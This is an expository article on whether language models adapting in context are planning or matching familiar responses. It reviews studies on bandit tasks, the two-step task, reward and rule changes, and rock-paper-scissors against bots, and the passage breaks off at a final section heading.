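# Whether in-context adaptation by language models reflects planning or heuristic response matching

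## What would count as planning, and what as heuristic matching

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on the text in front of it and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In-context adaptation is a change in the model's behavior that comes from the prompt or the conversation while the weights stay the same. For example, a model can lose the first round of a game, read the result, and play the second round differently. Researchers disagree about whether the model works out where each of its options would lead and takes the best one, or responds in the way that usually suits situations that look like the current one.

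Feedback reaches the model through its prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had three models choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards, a set-up known as a bandit. Each prompt described the problem and listed the earlier choices and their rewards. After the model chose a button, the result was added to the list for the next prompt. This list was the model's only memory of the game. Systems for longer tasks also save notes and later return them to the prompt. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) lists reflections, extracted insights and reusable workflows among such notes. It is much less clear how the network gets from this record to a different choice. Candidates include a kind of implicit statistical inference, components that continue patterns found earlier in the text, and small learning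 algorithms that run inside the network's activity, but none of these obviously favours either planning or heuristic matching.

The question is about as old as in-context adaptation itself. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, could often do a task without being trained specifically for it if the prompt contained worked examples, typically 10 to 100. They listed as a limitation that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned such tasks on the spot or recognised them from its training. By 2023 the argument had moved on to planning. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could supply the predictions for a search over possible plans. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models working alone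 could not plan even in a simple common-sense domain. Kambhampati, whose group ran those tests, argued in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models do "universal approximate retrieval", which means rebuilding plausible continuations from an enormous and unreliable memory. Those who thought models could plan were soon able to cite reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, and their results in competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues complain that both sides argued mainly from outcomes and seldom looked at the reasoning that produced them.

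### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. A state is the situation the agent is in. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A transition is the step from one state to the next that follows an action, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write the long-run value of taking action a in state s as

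Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R is the immediate reward, P the probability that state s′ comes next, V the value of being in s′, and γ a number that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, discounted by γ.

A learner can find this number in two ways. A model-based learner estimates what leads to what (P) and what is rewarded (R), then computes the value when it has to choose. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action and adjusts it after every experience. In the simplest version, the new value equals the old value plus α times the difference between the reward received and the old value, where the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off. Looking up a stored value takes almost no computation, but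 the value becomes outdated when the world changes, whereas computing it from a model takes a lot of computation but adjusts at once.

Planning is choosing an action by predicting the consequences of several possible actions and comparing them. It requires a world model, which is a representation of how an environment works that predicts what follows from an action and that the agent uses in choosing. The representation can be internal or written. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model similarly, as an agent's internal representation of an environment with its dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations. A network can also carry information about its surroundings that has no effect on what it does, but this doesn't count as a world model here because the network doesn't use it to choose actions.

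Heuristic response matching means choosing a response, without predicting its consequences, because the present context resembles ones where that response was fitting or successful. Model-free learning is a narrow case in which the resemblance is being in the same state as before. A language model can match against far more, because its training text contains chess puzzles, fables, game guides and forum arguments. It can find a fitting response there before it has received any reward in the current game.

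### Two doors

Suppose a player is in a lobby with two doors. Door A leads to room 1, worth 5 points, and door B leads to room 2, worth 3. The player has been through both doors many times. Then somebody carries the player into room 1 through a back entrance, and the room is now empty. Which door will the player choose after returning to the lobby?

A habit learner, meaning a purely model-free one, stores a value of 5 for door A and 3 for door B. Visiting the empty room changed neither value because the learner didn't get there by opening door A, so it still opens door A and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, this lowers door A's value to 2.5, and the learner switches on its next try. With a rate of 0.1, door A's value falls below door B's only after the learner has opened door A five times without reward (5 × 0.9⁵, about 2.95).

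A planner uses the facts that door A leads to room 1 and that room 1 now gives no reward. It compares 0 with the reward of 3 for door B and takes door B on the first try.

Door B is also the first choice of a player that merely matches familiar stories. Tales and puzzles in which the treasure has gone from one place tend to continue with the hero trying the other. The matcher needs no points and no map to produce that continuation. A coin toss would have got there half the time as well. So a single correct choice tells against the pure habit learner, a little, and does nothing to separate planning from matching. It takes variations on the story to do that, for instance these, with a matcher whose rule is "bad news about a room, so take the other door":

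| What the player learns | Habit learner | Planner | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 is now empty | A | B | B |
| Room 1 now holds 4 points | A | A | B |
| Room 1 is empty, and the doors have swapped destinations | A | A | B |

The habit learner is right in the last two rows by luck, which is another reason to look at the whole pattern of choices. A matcher's library, if larger, may well include stories about swapped doors, and then the matcher passes too. Each variation rules out only one particular shortcut, so the matching hypothesis can be tested only if its defender specifies in advance what the model is supposed to be matching.

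Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, gave eight models, all now several generations old, a text very close to this one. A lobby leads to two rooms, one on the way to a chest with 10 dollars and the other on the way to a chest with 50. The model is then told that the 10-dollar chest now holds 100 dollars, or that the inner doors have switched destinations, and has to say which way to go. Across all maps and wordings, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 out of 1 when the rewards changed and 0.60 when the layout changed. Momennejad and colleagues did not attribute even the correct answers to planning. On the small maps, the prompt had already spelled out every route from start to finish, so a model only had to change one step in a route it had been given.

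### Tests that could separate them

Changing the reward is the oldest test. It began with the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rodents explored a maze without food and then, once food appeared, quickly took the shortest route to it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a later version with two levers, each delivering a different flavour of pellet. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the animal ill on one flavour, then observes which lever it presses. Neither lever delivers pellets during this test, because new outcomes would let a habitual learner adjust. Russek and colleagues stress that a model-based learner is predicted to get the first choice right without retraining, which a model-free learner generally cannot do, rather than simply to adapt faster. Tests of language models should therefore also examine the first choice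 after the change.

The test does not carry over perfectly to language models, though. An animal has to remember what it learned, while a model can reread the full record at every step. The model also tends to get the news in words, and words like "the chest is empty" themselves suggest what to do next.

A test that changes the rules, so that an action leads somewhere new, is harder to pass without planning. Russek and colleagues examine a learner partway between a planner and a heuristic matcher. It stores which places it can expect to reach from each starting point (the successor representation) and multiplies those expectations by the current reward at each place. When room 1 empties, this learner switches to door B immediately, as a planner would. When the doors swap destinations, it still expects door A to lead to room 1, so it goes through door B into the empty room. *Toward the Emergence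 of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people, who see two chains of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. They then see only the last two links, with either the rewards or the final stimuli exchanged, and must choose between the two starting points, which they have not revisited. The idea extends furthest in games with unstated rules, as in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Ying and colleagues argue for such novel games because a player has to build its world model during play, from a limited number of moves.

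If the same few situations keep recurring, a system can score well on changed rewards and rules by using what Akam and colleagues call sophisticated habits, rather than by planning. They simulated the two-step task, a laboratory choice game, with an agent that used only a fixed table to choose its next action from the last round's events ("reward in this place, so press that"). Standard analyses would have classed its behaviour as model-based.

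Renaming the objects and actions in a problem removes the familiar wording that gives a language model an advantage. A planner that works from stated rules should do equally well whether the objects are called blocks or given nonsense names. Kambhampati reports that GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard exercise in restacking blocks, and that its performance collapsed when his group disguised the names of actions and objects. Ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the renamed problems. Success on renamed problems is better evidence for planning than failure is against it, because a reader can plan well and still lose track of a text full of meaningless terms.

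Requiring more steps makes it harder to succeed by matching stored examples, because the number of possible paths grows so quickly. One pair of doors gives two paths, but ten successive pairs give 1,024, and no library of stories covers them all. In the tests by Momennejad and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.99 on goals one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. On large maps with dense clusters of rooms, it could correctly list which rooms were connected, but in 30 attempts at its most deterministic setting it never found the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster. It invented doors or went round in circles. The model had the pieces of a world model but failed to use them. A falling score alone would not show that a model wasn't planning, because people and search programs also do worse as the number of steps grows.

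These tests all rely on observed behaviour. One can also inspect the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it gives its answer or move, to see whether it compares consequences. But a trace may contain lookahead that does not affect the final choice, as Chen and colleagues report for the deeper lookahead of language models playing four-in-a-row. To test for this, one can delete part of the trace, or alter the network's internal activity, and see whether the output changes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why this step is needed. They had models from three open families complete rhyming couplets, and trained probes (simple classifiers that detect specific information in a network's activity) at the end of the first line. In the largest model of each family, the probes detected the coming rhyme there. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at that point with activity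 from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the substituted rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The replacement had no apparent effect on the others. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, report a similar gap in a setting closer to adaptation, where open models encode new patterns defined in the prompt but struggle to act on them.

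### Where the planning could happen

The question "Does the model plan?" is ambiguous because planning could happen inside a single pass through the network, in the written reasoning trace, or in code and notes outside the model.

A language model passes text through a fixed stack of layers to predict the next token, and any planning within that pass is invisible from outside. The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) recount it in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Nainani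 and colleagues conclude that a model is planning for a later word if its activity encodes that word early, and if suppressing that encoding removes the word and also changes the words leading up to it. A model that chooses the word only on reaching it is improvising. *What's the plan?* (2026) likewise requires both an early representation of the goal word and an effect of that representation on the words in between, and reports evidence of both in 23 open models.

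This is a weaker sense of planning than the one defined above, because a model can aim at a word without comparing the outcomes of several actions, and rhyming involves no feedback. These experiments can establish that a model can represent, within a single forward pass, something about later text that influences its current output.

The model can do much more in a reasoning trace. Each token it writes becomes part of what it reads next, so it can write down a candidate move and the opponent's likely reply, then drop that move and try another. Computation grows with the length of the text. In the example of the doors, the trace would contain the two predicted payoffs and a comparison, and one could check whether changing a payoff in the trace changed which door the model chose.

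The harness is the software outside the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers. Much of the planning can happen there, as it does in the system of Hao and colleagues. Their program builds a tree of possible action sequences. It follows the branch that looks best so far, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. It then gets predictions of what each next action would lead to, continues to an end point, and uses the reward to revise its estimates back along the branch. It repeats these steps until it reaches its search limit. The model, LLaMA-33B, predicts the results of actions and its probabilities help to rate them, while ordinary code does the searching. On Blocks World problems of two to six steps, the combination succeeded 64% of the time, while the same model failed almost completely when asked to reason step by step.

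Hao and colleagues' argument has some tension in it, because they hold that language models lack an internal world model but then obtain one by asking the same language model what happens next. Their results suggest that LLaMA-33B lacked a procedure for using its knowledge more than it lacked the knowledge itself. The code also helped by listing the legal moves and measuring how close each position was to the goal. The whole system can fairly be said to plan, but it would be a stretch to say that LLaMA-33B does.

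*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to AI research, with a frozen model that uses a record of earlier experiments to predict how proposed ones will turn out. A person can also act as the harness. Kambhampati warns of the Clever Hans effect, in which someone who knows the answer keeps prompting until the model produces it, then credits the model with the solution. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner.

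### A range, with models at several points on it

Pure planning and pure matching are the ends of a range. The learner with stored destinations sits between them, as does nearly any real planner. A chess player who looks three moves ahead, for example, still has to judge the resulting position by rules of thumb. Practice can also move a learner along this range. Akam and colleagues note that trained animals at first adjust when a reward is devalued, but stop doing so after long enough training under the right conditions. Kambhampati similarly argues that training a language model further on solved planning problems may improve its guesses, but that it does so by turning planning into memory.

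In 2020, Brown and colleagues described a spectrum of this kind, from tasks that GPT-3 had met in the same form during training to skills it learned entirely afresh. They suspected that its place on the spectrum varied from task to task. Unscrambling words or using a made-up word looked like learning on the spot, whereas translation had to come from training. When Nainani and colleagues applied their criterion to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it improvised the couplet for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Its approach varied even among simple programming exercises. It planned in some, improvised in other, very similar ones, and at times switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

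## Learning from rewards: bandits and the two-step task

Psychologists and computer scientists studied how people, animals and programs learn from reward long before anyone studied it in language models. Researchers have since rewritten two of their standard tasks as text. In a bandit task, the player chooses among buttons whose average rewards are unknown. In the two-step task, a choice leads to one of two places, and the reward depends on the place. Most of the work with language models uses bandits, but only the two-step task gives the player anything to plan.

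### A good way to play a bandit

Suppose a player can press a red button or a blue button. Each gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. Pressing the button with the better average so far is exploitation, and pressing the other one to learn more about it is exploration. A player who only exploits is called greedy. Greedy players can get stuck on the worse button, because if the better one gives 0 on its first press, they may never try it again and so never learn that it is better.

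The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) avoids this by giving each button a bonus for having few presses. In the version that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *When Greedy Wins* (a different group from the one that studied four-in-a-row), the player presses the button a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + C √(log t / N(a))

Q(a) is the average reward from button a so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed it, t is the number of rounds so far, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant C sets the weight given to exploration, and Chen and colleagues use 0.5. A button's bonus shrinks when the player presses it and grows slowly while the player presses other buttons.

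Suppose that after 20 rounds the player has pressed red 16 times, with an average of 0.6, and blue 4 times, with an average of 0.2. Red scores 0.82 and blue 0.63, so UCB presses red. If it kept pressing red and the average stayed at 0.6, then by round 100 red would score 0.71 and blue 0.74. UCB would therefore press blue again before then.

The procedure requires only some arithmetic on the round number and two numbers per button. It never predicts what a press will lead to, so a model could play a bandit very well without planning.

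### GPT-4 and its predecessors

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, all released in 2023 and long since replaced. Their main problem had five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. An easier problem had four buttons, one with a reward rate of 75% and the others 25%. Most games lasted 100 rounds.

They varied the prompt in five ways:

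- the story, which was about pressing coloured buttons or about choosing adverts to show to users
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore
- whether it listed every past round or summarised the presses and average reward for each option
- whether the model had to name one option or give probabilities for all of them
- whether the model could reason in writing before it answered

This gives 32 prompts. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they ran it on only ten representative configurations in the main experiment.

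Only one configuration explored adequately on the harder problem. It combined GPT-4 with the button story, the hint, the summary, written reasoning (with an extra reminder to reason) and a temperature of zero. Over 40 games of 200 rounds each, it never chose the best button in the second half in about 3% of games, close to UCB's 2%. With the full list of rounds instead of the summary, this rose to 12%.

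In most of the other configurations, the model settled early on a worse button. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button after only a handful of tries in more than 60% of its 500-round games. In some configurations that asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept pressing all five buttons about equally often to the end.

Total reward would have hidden much of this. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB (0.63 against 0.55 on a rescaled measure, over ten games), even though it abandoned the best button in half of the games. Greedy play scores well in a short game if the early guess is right. It also scores well when the options' average rewards are far apart, and on the easier problem most configurations of GPT-4 did well by playing almost greedily. A report that a model "solves bandits" therefore means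 little unless it gives the number of rounds and the gap between the options.

### Bookkeeping, and what remains when it is right

Since the summary made such a difference, GPT-4 may have been failing at arithmetic as much as at exploration. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested this without exploration by giving each model a finished record of a five-button game and asking it to pick the button with the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the record grew longer and as the top two averages got closer. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, picked correctly every time. So GPT-4 often couldn't work out which button was ahead from the record alone, and the summary did that arithmetic for it.

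Better tracking of past rewards also has limits. Harris and Slivkins tested contextual bandits, where the best button depends on something the player sees before each press. When the player saw a pair of numbers, the GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression (fitting a straight-line formula to past rewards) was a practical upper limit on performance. In another version, the player saw objects in a room and the rewards didn't follow a straight line. There, the regression chose correctly only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse.

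A model can also calculate the right choice and then not make it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 rounds. In 87% of cases the model's written calculation gave the right button the highest score. Within those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. These two choices differ only when the top-scoring button is one the model has never pressed, so in that 58% the model failed to explore even though it had correctly calculated that it should.

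The same greedy behavior appears without the instructions. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 tried 6.5 buttons on average when they reasoned in writing, and they rarely tried a new one after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, they tried about 2.5. When the software pressed every button once at the start, the 27B model performed almost as well as UCB, which suggests that it could use information well enough when it didn't have to collect it.

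When one button appeared many times in the record, the smallest version, Gemma 2 2B, chose it 96% of the time, whatever reward that button had given. The 27B version did so only 14% of the time. The 2B model was continuing a pattern in the text, which isn't even model-free learning because the reward plays no part.

The gap between calculation and action is the most useful of these results for the dispute over planning. Anyone who read only Gemma's reasoning would have credited it with a principled strategy that it mostly didn't follow. But these are small models with no special training in long reasoning.

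### Training a model to explore

Training might fix greed. Chen and colleagues tried it on the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Training changes the weights, so it isn't in-context adaptation, but we can still ask the same question about how the trained model plays a new bandit.

One version of the 7B model received a reward during training whenever its choice matched UCB's. Over 300 rounds, the trained model pressed the best button 86% of the time, compared with 81% for UCB and 63% for the untrained model. But it was also greedier, and in about 8% of games it permanently stopped pressing the best button within the first 50 rounds. UCB did so in about 3% of games, and the untrained model never did.

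Its written reasoning shows why. In 98% of its rationales, the trained model used a formula like UCB's, but with log(N(a) + 1) in place of log t. The bonus then depends only on how often the player has pressed that button, so it doesn't grow while the button goes unpressed. In the earlier example, blue would stay at 0.52, below red's average of 0.6, and the player would never press blue again. The model also made arithmetic mistakes, and when its choice departed from the formula, it picked the greedy option more than 86% of the time.

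Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the teacher, UCB. As a game goes on, UCB's uncertainty about the average rewards shrinks and its choices become mostly greedy, so a model trained to imitate it can match most of those choices by being greedy throughout. The model learned this shortcut, which hurt its performance only in the rare games where exploration mattered.

### Reasoning models

The newest results suggest that long reasoning helps much more with interpreting evidence than with choosing what evidence to gather. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a game that scores these two abilities separately. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the odd one out. Only this answer counts, so the presses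 matter just for the information they give.

Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how much success each player lost by choosing presses badly and how much by misreading the results. In the eight models they tested with and without extended reasoning, it reduced the loss from misreading by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from bad presses by only 3.0. Several reasoning models interpreted the results at least as well as people did. Every model chose its presses worse than people did, though in one condition the difference was not statistically significant.

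Lack of effort doesn't explain this, at least in the case measured. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the rounds where it chose presses and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

In this game the most informative press is the button that already looks most likely to be the odd one out, so a good player keeps returning to it. This result therefore should not be read as more greed. GPT-5 without extended reasoning chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed late in a 15-round game had a 61% probability of being the odd one out given the evidence so far, compared with about 25% for a button picked at random. This is a large improvement for one model, though the average improvement across models is modest.

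### What the buttons are called

Unlike UCB, language models respond to the names of the options, and *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The bandit had three options, which in the main comparison always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The study measured regret, the reward a player misses by not always choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (always the worst option).

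Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the options had random strings as names, about the same as UCB's 0.15 (lower is better). It scored 0.00 when the options were accurately named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and 0.79 when Austin and colleagues swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". OLMo 3.1 32B scored 1.00 with swapped names in a story about recommending clothes, choosing the worst item in every round.

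Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much steadier. Its regret stayed near 0.15 under most names but rose to 0.56 in the clothing story when the names were misleading descriptions of clothes. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

It was reasonable for the models to start with the button marked "Highest". A person would do the same, and people usually choose a language model over a bandit algorithm because it can use what words mean. Harris and Slivkins found this ability useful when they had models propose options from very large sets, such as films to recommend. The models gave an ordinary bandit algorithm better options to choose from than methods without a language model did. But the misled models still failed to check the label, even though there was no noise and they could have found the truth in two more presses.

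Austin and colleagues also lowered all three rewards by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stay the same, so a player that compares them should behave as before. Yet the models explored much more, except where they were already trying everything. A follow-up fixed the model's first choice and varied its reward. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the chance of trying something else next rose sharply once the reward fell below zero. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned from training text to expect rewards on a certain scale. Minus signs usually accompany bad news, and the models respond accordingly, which is a clear case of heuristic response matching. More exploration isn't necessarily an improvement. When a prompt warned the models about the names and told them to explore, regret usually fell if the names were misleading and rose if they were accurate.

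### Does the feedback do anything?

If names and signs have this much influence, models may hardly use the rewards. They might improve only because a longer prompt contains more text about the task. Two groups tested this by altering the feedback.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned classification tasks into contextual bandits. In one task, the model reads a bank customer's question, guesses which of 77 categories it belongs to, and is told only whether the guess was right. Its earlier questions, guesses and results go into the next prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% this way. When Monea and colleagues removed or reversed the results, accuracy hardly improved.

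A repeat of the test used meaningless category names, so that the model couldn't guess from the wording. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. It didn't improve without feedback, so the rewards matter.

The models learned best when the prompt contained only their correct guesses. When it contained every guess, right and wrong, the simplest method failed to learn. A second method, which showed the model a random tenth or so of its past guesses, handled mistakes and 10% false feedback better, but it too worked best with correct guesses alone. Without the mistakes, the prompt is a list of solved examples, and the model can answer a new question by matching it to a similar one it got right before. Mistakes also carry little information in these tasks, since each rules out only one category in 77, so ignoring them hurts learning less than it would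 in a game with three buttons. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their errors to learn from them.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) kept failed attempts in the prompt and got better results, though on quite different tasks. One was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution, received a score for each step, and tried again with all its earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. After 50 attempts, it had solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts, even with a perfect checker to choose the best one.

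Song and colleagues then set every score to zero, kept only the last three attempts, or asked for something different each time without giving scores. Each change made performance worse. In a further test, the model tried to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon levelled off. The scores must have supplied information that wasn't already in the model.

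Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning emerges inside the model because the process behaves as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, an argument they call a duck test. But a model that imitates its highest-scoring attempts, with some variation, would pass most of the same test. The set-up also contributed to the results. In the most successful version, the software alternated between telling the model to explore and telling it to exploit, although the model did nearly as well (84%) when it decided for itself. In the Game of 24, the scores came from a second call to GPT-4.1, which judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. That judgment is a prediction about consequences, so any planning in this system happens partly in the scoring.

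### Why a bandit cannot settle the matter

Bandits have a more basic limitation as tests of planning. Austin and colleagues define a bandit as having a single state and so no transitions, which means that pressing red doesn't change the choices the player faces next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat exploration and planning as separate abilities and claim to test only exploration. A model that explores badly may still be able to plan in a game where its moves affect later choices.

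A bandit does involve planning in one sense, because each press changes what the player knows, and an ideal player would think ahead about what it might learn. Guiomar and colleagues calculated perfect play for their game this way, working through every state of belief the player could reach. But UCB does well in ordinary bandits without such lookahead, so success in a bandit isn't evidence of planning.

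### The two-step task

The two-step task adds the state transitions that bandits lack. The player chooses A or B. A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The player then either receives a reward or doesn't. (In the usual version the player makes a second choice on reaching the state, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The chance of a reward in each state drifts during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

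Suppose all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. The player chooses A, happens to take the rare path to Y, and gets a reward of 1.

A model-free learner credits the action it took. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, while B stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

A model-based learner credits the place where it found the reward, so Y rises to 0.75 and X stays at 0.5. It then works out what each action is worth:

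A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It switches to B, an action that has not yet earned it anything, because B is the better way to reach Y. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

| What happens after choosing A | Model-free value of A | Model-free next choice | Model-based values of A and B | Model-based next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, reward | 0.75 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
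| X, no reward | 0.25 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Y, reward | 0.75 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
| Y, no reward | 0.25 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

The two learners disagree only after a rare transition. Experimenters therefore count how often a player repeats its choice after each combination of transition (common or rare) and outcome (rewarded or unrewarded). People usually show a mixture of the two learners' patterns.

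Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 the two-step task and reported signs of model-based learning. The same model earned more than people in a bandit while showing no sign of deliberate exploration, which illustrates how loosely earning rewards and exploring deliberately are connected. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) later included the two-step task in *CogBench*, a set of seven psychology experiments that they ran on 35 models. Across the set, larger models and models trained on human feedback generally performed better and behaved more like people. How model-based a model looked also depended partly on the wording of the prompt. Asking models to step back and consider the general principle first made their choices more model-based, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning mainly improved their handling of probabilities.

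Even a perfect model-based pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that used a fixed table but whose choices looked like planning. Their objection applies to the four cases above, because a table with four rules reproduces the last column exactly, without values or probabilities: after a reward at X, choose A; after no reward at X, choose B; after a reward at Y, choose B; after no reward at Y, choose A.

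A longer history can distinguish a planner from a table that responds only to the last round. Suppose Y has given rewards so often that its value is 0.9, while the value of X is 0.2. The player chooses B, reaches Y and this time gets no reward. The value of Y falls to 0.45, but B is still worth more than A (0.375 to 0.275), so the planner stays with B, while the table switches to A. However, a larger table could cover the last two or three rounds, and would be harder to distinguish from a planner.

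A language model may also pass because it learned such a table from its training text, whereas an animal or a person would need a lot of practice to build one up. Neuroscientists have written about the two-step task since 2011, and their papers explain at length what a model-based learner does after a rare transition. If GPT-3 recognised the task from the prompt, it could have reproduced the pattern because its training text contained the right answer.

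Swapping the paths partway through the game would make this much less likely to work. Suppose X is worth 0.75 and Y is worth 0.5, and the record shows that A now leads to Y 70% of the time and B leads to X equally often. A planner values A at 0.575 and B at 0.675, so it chooses B. A player relying on the fixed table, or on a remembered account of the standard task, would still choose A after a reward at X.

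## Adapting to an opponent in repeated games

A model might pass the two-step task because its training text describes how to play it. This explanation is less likely when the model has to learn an opponent's habits, because an experimenter can choose those habits after the model is trained and keep them secret. Rock-paper-scissors is convenient for such tests because its rules are simple and familiar, so the only difficulty is predicting the opponent's next move.

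In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can exploit a player who picks moves at random, but that player wins only a third of the rounds on average, however predictable the opponent is. To win more often, a player has to detect a pattern in the opponent's moves and exploit it.

### Fifteen bots

The largest test of this kind comes from Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. In November and December 2025, they tested four reasoning models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of rock, paper, scissors against each of 15 simple bots. Each game had 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The bots and the data on 411 human players came from Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals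 limits in adaptive sequential behavior*.

Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule would win about 90% of rounds. The other eight record the player's habits, predict the next move and always play whatever beats it.

| Bots | What the bot's next move depends on | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Its own last move | Well above chance | Well above chance | Well above chance |
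| 3 and 4 | The player's last move | Well above chance | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| 5 and 6 | Its own last move and the last result | Near chance | Near chance | Above chance |
| 7 | The last result and its own last two moves | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| 8 to 15 | The player's habits | Below chance against the hardest two | Below chance against the hardest two | Slightly above chance against the hardest two |

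Overall, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and approached their best win rates much sooner. Wang and colleagues report that people eventually reached similar rates, but this can hardly be true for bots 5 and 6, against which people averaged near chance over the whole game.

GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, although it had more evidence to use. By the last round, its prompt listed 299 earlier rounds, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't combine the information in such a long record.

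The models had an advantage over people in this comparison, because each round's new query contained all the earlier moves and told the model to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the two moves and the result after each round, and then had to remember them. Limited memory may therefore explain some of their difficulty with the more complicated bots. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, which models the same human games, likewise finds that people readily exploit simple transitions, such as rock always following paper, but struggle with longer dependencies.

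### Programs that predict each player

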